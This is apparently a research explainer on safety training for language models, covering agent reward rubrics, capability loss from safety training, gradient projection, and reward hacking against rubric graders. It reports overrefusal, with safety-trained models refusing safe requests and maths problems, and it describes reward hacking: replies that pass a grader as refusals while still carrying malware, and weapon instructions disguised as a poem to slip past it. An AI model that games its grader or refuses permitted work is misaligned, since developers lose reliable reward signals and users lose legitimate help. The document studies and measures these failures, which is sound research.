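### Rewards for agents

An agent can do harm before it writes a final answer, for example by deleting files. *SafeSearch* (2025) addresses a simple case, an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Scoring only the final answer did too little to encourage safe searching, so *SafeSearch* adds a second reward term that rewards safe search queries and penalises unsafe ones.

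Agents with more tools need more checks. *RUBAS* scores everything the agent does during a task, using a rubric with four dimensions:

- **Tool use.** Did the agent call the tools it needed and avoid forbidden ones?
- **Arguments.** Did it pass acceptable inputs to those tools, without passwords or excessive payments, for example?
- **Response.** Was the final message safe?
- **Helpfulness.** Did it complete a legitimate task?

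GPT-5.1 writes the tasks and a rubric for each one. A guard model checks whether the agent refused, and ordinary code checks every other criterion. This makes the grading more predictable than in Mu and colleagues' method.

The reward is a weighted average:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad r_i=2\,\frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}c_{ij}}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}}-1$$

Here *c_ij* is 1 if the agent meets criterion *j* in dimension *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and α_ij is the weight of that criterion. Each dimension's score, *r_i*, runs from −1 to 1. The weights of the dimensions, *w_i*, depend on the kind of task:

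| Task | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

An unfinished run gets a reward of −0.5 regardless of what the agent did. A finished run loses 0.6 if the agent leaves out its reasoning. Without this penalty, skipping the reasoning could help the agent meet the safety criteria.

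### Rubrics compared with a simpler rule

The developers compared this reward with a rule that checks only whether the agent finished, refused and called tools:

$$R_{\text{rule}}=\begin{cases}C\,T & \text{benign task}\\ C\,S\,T & \text{sensitive task}\\ C\,F\,(1-T) & \text{harmful task}\end{cases}$$

*C* is 1 if the agent finished, *T* is 1 if it called a tool, *S* is 1 if all the tools it called were safe, and *F* is 1 if it refused. Each is 0 otherwise. The rule only requires the agent to call some tool, so an agent that opens a calculator to answer a question about the weather still gets the full score.

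The rule also doesn't distinguish between degrees of bad behaviour. Suppose an agent with a harmful task calls a forbidden tool and then refuses to continue. The rule gives it 0, the same as an agent that carries out the whole task. Under the rubric, the agent that stops fails on tool use but can pass on arguments and response, for a total of (−3 + 0.5 + 2.5) / 6 = 0, while an agent that fails all three gets −1. If no agent in a GRPO group refuses cleanly, the rule provides no training signal, but the rubric still gives less harmful attempts higher scores.

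These are the results for the untrained models and three rewards. Average risk combines four safety benchmarks, and lower is better. The other two columns measure whether the model can call functions correctly and whether it avoids making things up when it uses tools:

| Model and reward | Average risk | Function calling | Avoiding invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 52.7% | 83.7% | 33.6% |
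| Qwen3-8B, simple rule | 24.2% | 80.8% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, guard model | 26.0% | 79.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, rubric | 15.9% | 79.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 54.8% | 85.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, simple rule | 26.4% | 81.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, guard model | 27.7% | 82.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, rubric | 24.8% | 82.5% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, untrained | 37.1% | 68.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, simple rule | 24.6% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
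| GLM-4.7-Flash, guard model | 20.7% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, rubric | 28.2% | 71.0% | 18.5% |

Training with the rubric reward made Qwen3-8B clearly safer than training with the rule reward, but on Qwen3-14B the rubric's lead was only 1.6 points, which could be chance. Each of the three rewards alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained models.

The GLM results show why agents also need two kinds of test. The rule and the guard model seem to have produced safer agents than the rubric, but those agents could no longer call functions. They repeated text or did nothing, and this also happened with two more random seeds.

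The developers also fine-tuned the models on another model's safe runs, without reinforcement learning, but this worked less well than the rubric. Qwen3-8B became more vulnerable to instructions hidden in tool outputs, which succeeded in 21.9% of tests, up from 5.5%. With the rubric, the rate was 0.1%.

The developers also removed one dimension at a time. Removing the response dimension lowered the safety score (100% minus the average risk) by 12 points, and removing the tool-use dimension lowered it by 5.7. Removing the argument dimension raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered the function-calling score by 3.8. Checking arguments therefore seems to help the agent use its tools properly but to lower its safety score.

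A weighted average can also let success in one dimension offset a failure in another. For example, an agent might complete a sensitive task perfectly except that it passes private data to a tool, and so fails the whole argument dimension. Its reward would be (2.5 − 2 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 8.5, or 0.53. That is higher than the −0.18 for an agent that refuses and calls no tools, which fails on tool use and helpfulness. Developers can mark a criterion as non-negotiable, but breaking it penalises only the dimension it belongs to. Multiplying the reward by zero after a serious violation, as ASCL does for invented rules, would be safer here, though it would lose the partial credit that makes the rubric informative.

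The method also depends on the quality of GPT-5.1's rubrics. The developers compared them with human-revised versions for 200 tasks. Both sets gave broadly similar scores, but the revised rubrics were generally stricter, so some behaviour rewarded in training would not have satisfied a careful human reviewer.

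## Does safety training cost general capability?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it worse at maths, coding or following instructions. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. In 2024, Mu and colleagues found no clear sign of it, but later experiments on reasoning models showed losses of up to 39 percentage points. The size of the loss depends heavily on the training data and method.

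### The 2024 tests

Mu and colleagues ran their three largest chatbots on subsets of four standard benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Lambada asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. These are the scores with their standard errors:

| Benchmark | Helpful-only | Human labels | Rules |
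|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.9% ± 0.8 | 75.6% ± 0.8 | 74.4% ± 0.9 |
| Lambada | 90.9% ± 1.3 | 91.9% ± 1.2 | 90.0% ± 1.3 |
| HellaSwag | 94.0% ± 1.1 | 94.4% ± 1.0 | 94.1% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 38.5% ± 2.0 | 39.8% ± 2.0 | 38.8% ± 2.0 |

The team concluded that the rules had no impact on these benchmarks, but the scores are also consistent with a modest loss. On MMLU, the rule-trained chatbot scored 1.5 points lower than the helpful-only one. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(0.8² + 0.9²), or 1.2 points. The true effect could then plausibly range from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 0.9. On GPQA, it could range from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 5.8.

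These ranges are probably too wide, because the chatbots presumably answered the same questions and a hard question lowers all their scores. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but the paper reports only totals. The results rule out a collapse in general ability, though a loss of two or three points is still possible.

The benchmarks also cover a narrow set of skills. None of them asks the chatbot to write a program or follow a list of instructions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, show why this matters. They trained two chatbots on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation:

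| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 72.1% |
| GPQA | 22.9% | 26.9% | 34.2% | 31.0% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 67.3% | 43.3% | 64.3% | 51.9% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| AdvGLUE (deliberately misleading wording) | 46.3% | 34.5% | 77.6% | 66.9% |

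The Llama model's IFEval score fell by 24 points, but a developer who tested the model only on MMLU and GPQA would have seen almost no harm.

Mu and colleagues' chatbots may well have lost less general capability, because the team mixed safety data into ordinary training, whereas Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained on safety data alone. In Mu and colleagues' version with human labels, safety examples made up only about 3% of the supervised data. But their 2024 paper has no test like IFEval, so it would not have detected a loss in instruction-following.

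### Reasoning lost as safety returned

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "safety tax" for reasoning models in *Safety Tax*. They studied a simplified two-stage process in which a developer trains an ordinary chatbot to reason, then trains it on safety data. For the first stage, they used three public reasoning models that other teams had built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot. For the second, they fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful prompts with safe responses.

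They compared two safety datasets. In DirectRefusal, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The examples from SafeChain have long chains of thought, written by another reasoning model, that work out why the request is harmful. These are the results for the reasoning model s1.1-32B. The last column gives the share of 1,000 new harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, according to a moderation model:

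| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training raised the average test score by 23 points but more than tripled the share of harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on the tests than the chatbot it came from. SafeChain halved the share of harmful answers and lowered the average score by 7 points.

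A loss of capability doesn't always come with a gain in safety. On another of the three models, LIMO-32B, training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The SafeChain paper had reported that its dataset could improve reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues thought their result contradicted this, but they used only harmful prompts from SafeChain, and the full dataset also contains benign ones. That difference could explain the disagreement.

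The experiment is close to a worst case for capability loss, because the safety stage included no maths problems or other ordinary tasks to help preserve the model's earlier abilities. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and cautioned that reinforcement learning might give different results.

### Training on another model's words

Training on SafeChain lowered the third model's GPQA score by only one point. This was a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's text, so Huang and colleagues suggested that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself. However, harmful answers also fell less in this model (from 50.7% to 42.1%), so the training may have changed it less overall.

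Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. In distribution-grounded refinement, the model to be trained first rewrites each chain of thought and answer in the dataset in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) or contains commentary on the task instead of the rewritten text, filters reject it and the original text stays in the dataset.

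The team applied this to three datasets of about 1,000 examples and fine-tuned s1.1-7B on each. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts:

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
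| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting helped with all three datasets, but even the best result was 9 points below the original model's. The larger s1.1-32B's average on a slightly different set of tests fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after training on DirectRefusal's original text, and to 60.1% after training on the rewritten text.

The pattern across datasets suggests that rewriting also helps by breaking up formulaic text, in addition to matching the model's style. The two large gains came from DirectRefusal, which repeats a single sentence, and R1-ACT, whose chains of thought follow a fixed three-step structure. Kim and Kim's experiments with stock refusals also suggest that repeated wording causes problems.

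For a second kind of evidence, Xie and colleagues took 600 examples from DirectRefusal and raised the share that were rewritten from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers to maths problems became more like those it had written before safety training. The rise in accuracy supports their case, but the similarity adds little, because a model that stops solving maths problems will write different answers whatever caused the failure.

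Some of the apparent loss of reasoning ability may be overrefusal. The team attributed the low word overlap between the new and old maths answers to safety phrases that the models kept repeating from their training data. If so, the models were refusing maths problems. Benchmarks score both refusals and failed calculations as wrong, so developers need to count refusals separately to know which problem they have.

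The limit of 5,000 tokens for each chain of thought and answer combined also makes these scores harder to interpret. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the Qwen chatbot it came from scored 57.4%. The reasoning model probably ran out of tokens on many questions. If so, any training that changes the length of a model's chain of thought will also change its score.

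Much less training can be enough to produce refusals. Training on ten examples from any of the three datasets raised the average share of safe responses from 38% to between 88% and 98%. But the resulting models answered only 30% to 52% of XSTest's safe prompts.

Changing fewer parameters also seems to help. When the team trained only a small set of added parameters on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, the model gave 98.7% safe responses and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its original score. The matching run on the original text did not change the safety scores at all, so it seems to have failed and provides little evidence about the value of rewriting.

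### Learning from the model's own answers

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that training a model to imitate fixed safety data is a second source of the tax, even when the model wrote the data itself. Their alternative is on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it writes during training.

In OPSA, the model answers a prompt without special instructions. A frozen copy of the same model receives the prompt and the answer, along with an added instruction that encourages refusal if the prompt is harmful and helpfulness if it is benign. At each point in the answer, the copy assigns probabilities to the next token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards them. Where the two sets of probabilities are already close, training changes almost nothing. On harmful prompts, they differ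 most in the first ten tokens, where an answer turns towards refusal or compliance.

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These are averages over the five models. The safety score is 100% minus the average of three rates of harmful answers and two rates of needless refusals:

| Training | Maths, science and coding | Safety score |
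|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 67.2% |
| Another model's text | 63.8% | 74.5% |
| The model's own text | 64.8% | 85.7% |
| OPSA | 67.9% | 89.7% |

Switching to the model's own text recovered one point of capability, and OPSA recovered three more, so how the model learned from the text mattered more in this experiment than who wrote it. But OPSA also had other advantages. It learned from full sets of probabilities instead of single words, and the team chose its safety instruction from 30 candidates by testing how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one.

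PPO and GRPO are also on-policy, which may be another reason Mu and colleagues saw so little capability loss. But on-policy training alone doesn't prevent that loss. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a single reward for safe responses. Its average score on five capability benchmarks fell from 65.5% to 62.1% with PPO and to 61.8% with GRPO.

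### Four rewards for harmful prompts, three for benign ones

SAVeR² is an attempt to make a reasoning model safe with GRPO without reducing its general capability. It begins with a short warm-up, in which the model learns from 100 examples to assess a request, explain what is harmful about it, refuse, and suggest a safe alternative.

Next, the warmed-up model answers each candidate training prompt several times. The team drops the easiest tenth of the prompts and samples mostly from those of medium difficulty. When they chose prompts at random instead, training did not converge.

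During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o grades each response to a harmful prompt on four points:

- **Safety reasoning.** Does the chain of thought identify the risks without exploring how to carry out the harm?
- **Non-maliciousness.** Are the chain of thought and the answer free of harmful content?
- **Consistency.** Does the answer follow from the chain of thought?
- **Usefulness.** Does the answer refuse clearly and offer safe advice?

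Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the reward is the sum of the scores. To make the grading more accurate, another model first writes notes on each prompt, such as a list of its risks. GPT-4o's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.10 with the notes and 0.16 without them.

The rewards have to be used together, because a model that wrongly judges a request to be harmless and then fulfils it can earn full marks for consistency. The other rewards have to penalise the harm. When the team removed the non-maliciousness reward from the 7-billion-parameter model's training, its safety score on the StrongReject benchmark fell from 99.6% to 78.2%, the largest drop from removing any part.

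Grading the chain of thought clearly improved the reasoning itself. Another benchmark, Beyond Safe Answers, checks whether a model correctly identifies the risk while it reasons. The original 7-billion-parameter model did so 24.6% of the time, and SAVeR² raised this to 77.9%. Plain GRPO reached only 27.3%, although 98.8% of its final answers were safe. Rewarding safe outcomes had taught the model to avoid harmful answers but not to recognise why the requests were harmful.

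For benign prompts that look harmful, the reward has three parts: whether the chain of thought concludes that the request is harmless, whether the answer is consistent with that conclusion, and whether the answer is useful. The training mixture also includes maths, coding and general-knowledge problems, with rewards for correct solutions.

### Removing the conflict between two gradients

Safety training can damage reasoning even when safety and reasoning data are mixed, because the two goals can require opposite changes to the same parameters. SAVeR² therefore corrects each safety update before applying it.

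The gradient of a score is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the score fastest. Call the gradient of the safety score *g_s* and that of the reasoning score *g_r*. Their inner product, ⟨*g_s*, *g_r*⟩, shows whether they conflict. If it is negative, a small step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. The corrected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min\bigl(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle\bigr)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

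If *g_s* and *g_r* don't conflict, the minimum is zero and *g_s* is unchanged. Otherwise, the formula removes the part of *g_s* that points against *g_r*. The result is the closest direction to *g_s* that doesn't lower the reasoning score.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with *g_s* = (1, 3) and *g_r* = (1, −1). The inner product is 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2, so the gradients conflict. The squared length of *g_r* is 1² + (−1)² = 2. The corrected gradient is therefore (1, 3) + (2/2) × (1, −1) = (2, 2), and its inner product with *g_r* is zero.

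The full update also adds the reasoning gradient, so that the model keeps learning to reason. With a step size of 0.01, the approximate effects are:

| Update | Change in safety score | Change in reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety gradient, (1, 3) | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Corrected safety gradient, (2, 2) | +0.08 | 0 |
| Corrected plus reasoning gradient, (3, 1) | +0.06 | +0.02 |

The correction avoids the loss in reasoning but reduces the safety gain by a fifth. It protects only reasoning, so adding the reasoning gradient reduces the safety gain further.

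*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) projected gradients to reduce the tax before SAVeR² did. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compute gradients on small sets of ordinary data and remove any part of the safety gradient that lies along them, whether it helps or hurts. After their two-stage training, this raised Qwen2.5's IFEval score from 51.9% to 64.0%, almost its original level. For Llama 3.1, it raised the score from 43.3% to 57.7%, but the safety score on WildChat prompts fell from 59.4% to 45.8%.

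### Why the guarantee is limited

The zero in the table is a first-order result, so it ignores curvature in the reasoning score. Real scores curve, so a training step can still lower the score even if the score's initial rate of change along that step is zero.

To extend the example, suppose the reasoning score is −(*x*² + *y*²)/2 and the parameters are now (−1, 1). The score there is −1, and the gradient is (1, −1), as before. The original safety step moves the parameters to (−0.99, 1.03) and lowers the score by 0.0205. The corrected step moves them to (−0.98, 1.02) and lowers the score by 0.0004, which is 98% less.

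Sun, Liu and colleagues prove a limit on what remains:

$$\text{safety tax}\;\le\;\frac{L}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2\,\lVert d_t\rVert^2$$

Here *L* limits how sharply the reasoning score curves, η_t is the size of step *t*, and *d_t* is the full update direction. In the example, *L* is 1 and the bound for the corrected step is exactly 0.0004. Small steps keep the bound low, but it is never zero while the model is learning. The paper doesn't estimate *L* for a real model, so the bound gives no figure for the possible loss. Sun, Zhang and colleagues say their own similar result is not "a global guarantee" of preserved capability.

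SAVeR² may also weaken the protection by applying it to the reasoning problems that need it least. When the gradients conflict strongly, the correction removes much of the safety signal. To avoid this, the method scores a batch of reasoning problems by how much each one conflicts with the safety gradient and keeps those with the least conflict.

In the two-parameter example, suppose one problem has the gradient (1, −1) and another has (1, 1). The second doesn't conflict with the safety gradient, so the method would keep it and drop the first. It would then apply the safety gradient (1, 3) unchanged, which would make the model worse at the first problem.

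### Did SAVeR² eliminate the tax?

Sun, Liu and colleagues describe their method as effectively eliminating the safety tax. These are the capability scores before and after training, with the number of questions in each of the smaller benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 1.5B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 30.0% → 33.3% | 56.7% → 56.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 79.8% → 77.8% | 92.8% → 93.1% | 94.0% → 93.2% |
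| LiveCodeBench (166) | 13.3% → 13.9% | 39.8% → 33.7% | 50.0% → 51.2% |
| HumanEval (164) | 65.2% → 72.0% | 89.6% → 90.2% | 88.4% → 90.2% |
| MMLU | 41.4% → 40.0% | 48.6% → 50.4% | 67.7% → 64.6% |
| **Average** | **45.9% → 47.4%** | **65.5% → 64.8%** | **73.3% → 73.8%** |

The average rises for two models and falls for the third. The paper defines the tax as any drop in reasoning performance, so by that definition the 7-billion-parameter model still shows one.

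Most of these changes are too small to interpret. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.67 points in the average. The largest model's average would have fallen slightly if it had not solved one more AIME problem after training.

On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 56 problems, down from 66 originally. This drop could also be due to chance. The count had already fallen to 58 after the warm-up, which used only 100 examples. A drop that large after so little training suggests that the original score may have been high by chance.

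MMLU is more informative because it has more than 12,000 questions. The score fell by 3.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 for the smallest. It also fell from 86.6% to 85.3% for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, for which the paper gives no other capability score. If the team used the whole test, the drops in the two larger models are unlikely to come from the choice of questions. But the 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.8 points, so the effect may vary from one training run to another. The tables have no error bars or repeated runs to show how much it varies.

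SAVeR² preserved more capability than plain GRPO. At 7 billion parameters, the average score was 64.8% with SAVeR² and 61.8% with GRPO. It is less clear whether the projection explains the difference. Without it, the model scored about 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and solved two fewer LiveCodeBench problems, but both differences could be due to chance. Without the ordinary reasoning data, the MATH-500 score fell by the same amount and the model solved six fewer LiveCodeBench problems.

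The team also tried two benchmarks of professional work. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.8% to 49.6% on GDPval and from 16.0% to 15.7% on ProfBench. These results make a large loss of professional skill less likely, though a model trained on STAR-1 scored almost the same.

The capability scores also leave out the effect of the benign prompts. The team compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without them:

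| Model | XSTest refused | OKTest refused | FalseReject refused | Average refused | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SAVeR² without benign prompts | 42.0% | 36.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with benign prompts | 10.0% | 18.0% | 39.0% | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The benign prompts more than halved needless refusals but lowered safety by 3 points. The training prompts came from FalseReject, but the improvement was larger on XSTest, so what the model learned applied beyond one dataset. Even so, the finished model refused nearly five times as many safe requests as the original.

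The grading instructions for overrefusal may limit the improvement. They award a fifth of the marks for explaining why the risky parts of a request couldn't be answered directly. A harmless question has no risky parts, so a plain answer to it may score lower than one with an unnecessary warning.

The safety scores reported with the capability results match those of the version trained without benign prompts, which refused almost half of the safe requests in these tests. The claim of preserved capability therefore seems to apply to that version. The paper gives no maths, coding or knowledge scores for the version that refused fewer safe requests.

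## Can a model learn to please the grader instead of following the policy?

Yes. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the reward without producing the improvement the designers wanted. With written rules, this can happen because the grader makes mistakes or because the rules leave something out.

Suppose a chatbot answers a request for malware with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that. For reference, here is the kind of code to watch out for", followed by a working program. If the grader misclassifies the program as a harmless warning, the reply scores as a correct refusal, and training will produce more replies like it. The rule is fine here, and a more accurate grader would solve the problem.

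A more accurate grader can't fix a faulty rule. Mu and colleagues' rules for soft refusals penalize language that implies urgency, such as "You must do this immediately." That suits most conversations about self-harm. But a user who has just taken an overdose needs to call an ambulance at once, and a reply that said so would lose points even if the grader made no mistakes.

### A weak grader and a strong one

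The most detailed measurements of both problems come from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions, about 12,500 in medicine and 19,800 in science, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

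A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its judgments did not affect the reward. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed with the majority on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected:

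$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion for 300 test prompts. *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k*, *N_k* is 1 if the credit is new, and *J_k* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three judges reject only the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. A newly credited criterion counts as a real gain if even one judge accepts it, so the measure is cautious.

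| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved, according to the panel. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

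The rate would also rise if a model ran out of real improvements, because mistakes would then make up a larger share of any new credit. Scores on an outside test are better evidence of harm. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6%.

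The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members and both training graders with human experts on about 3,200 judgements per subject, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. The strong grader scored about 80% in both subjects, no worse than the panel members. So some of the credit the panel rejected in the strong grader's runs may have been deserved.

### Three ways to misread a rule

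Across the four runs, the team collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. They had GPT-5.4 explain each error in general terms, then grouped the explanations into three types. The safety examples here are invented:

- **Accepting part of a rule (36%).** A rule for replies about self-harm requires an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state. The grader credits "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", which only apologises.
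- **Reading in something the answer never states (35%).** A rule requires a statement of inability to comply. The chatbot writes "Let's talk about something more positive", and the grader infers a refusal.
- **Accepting something merely related (29%).** A rule requires the chatbot to encourage the user to seek professional help. The grader credits a remark that therapy has become more common.

The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A stronger grader seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

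This supports writing rules that each test one thing, as most of Mu and colleagues' propositions do. Their best grader was least accurate on a proposition that tests two things, whether an answer is complete and whether it is accurate.

### Higher scores for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the rubric itself was at fault. They took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the panel compare its answers with those of the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

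| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including things, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but can't list every way an answer might mislead.

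The trained model's answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. They met more of the criteria for inclusion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%). These are correlations, and the team did not train a model on a more balanced rubric to test the explanation.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions, which may have exaggerated the result. They had to rate conciseness separately and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The rating for factual correctness also depended on the number of errors, so a longer answer could lose marks even if each claim was just as reliable. The comparison shows that the rubric missed qualities these judges were instructed to value, and most patients would probably value them too.

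### What carries over to refusal rules

None of these experiments trained a model to refuse. Hard refusals are probably less vulnerable to padding, because Mu and colleagues' rules for them are mostly prohibitions. Of the 15 propositions they scored for a hard refusal, 12 describe things that should be absent, including any content beyond a brief refusal. Only the apology and the statement of inability reward the chatbot for including something. These counts don't show how heavily each rule is weighted, but a chatbot couldn't easily raise this score by writing more.

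Soft refusals are more vulnerable to this problem because six of their 18 propositions reward specific content, such as sympathy, a disclaimer or encouragement to seek help. A chatbot could learn a single sympathetic paragraph that satisfies all six and send it to every distressed user, much as the overtrained models in Constitutional AI repeated boilerplate comfort.

Prohibitions also change which grading error is dangerous. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, every criterion described something desirable, so a model gained when the grader wrongly marked a criterion as met. For the proposition "contains disallowed content", a chatbot gains when the grader wrongly marks it false, for instance because the instructions for making a weapon are written as a poem. The grader's 97% accuracy on this proposition in the gold set doesn't show how often it would miss content that a chatbot had learned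 to disguise.

The medical rubrics differed from question to question, whereas Mu and colleagues applied the same short list of rules to every prompt of a given response type. A trick that exploits one of these rules can therefore work on thousands of prompts, but a short list is also easier to study closely and correct.

### Planting a bias to see when a model finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of the grader's biases or when the model begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

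$$R=R_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where *R*_clean is the ordinary rubric score and *b* is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The environment records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see when the bonus starts to rise while the clean score stalls or falls.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. For each task they planted four features in separate runs: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs:

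| Planted feature | Task | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Rigid format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares the odds that a good answer had the feature with the odds that a poor answer had it. Hacking began later when the feature was rarer in good answers than in poor ones. The researchers suggest that rewarding good answers also reinforces the features that often appear in them. Six runs are too few to confirm this, but the idea is worrying for safety training because every ideal hard refusal contains an apology. If a grader gave apologies too much credit, a chatbot would probably learn to exploit that quite early.

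Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%, but training with the self-praise bonus, which the model hacked, lowered it to 36.1%.

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores in the training logs but isn't told the planted feature. It compares early answers with late ones, infers what the model may be exploiting, and searches for the step where the change began. It flagged all six hacked runs, and the best version's estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also flagged all six, but their estimates were off by averages of 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs.

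This comparison included only hacked runs, so it doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms. After an alert, a person still has to work out whether to change the rule or the grader.

### Hiding part of the rubric

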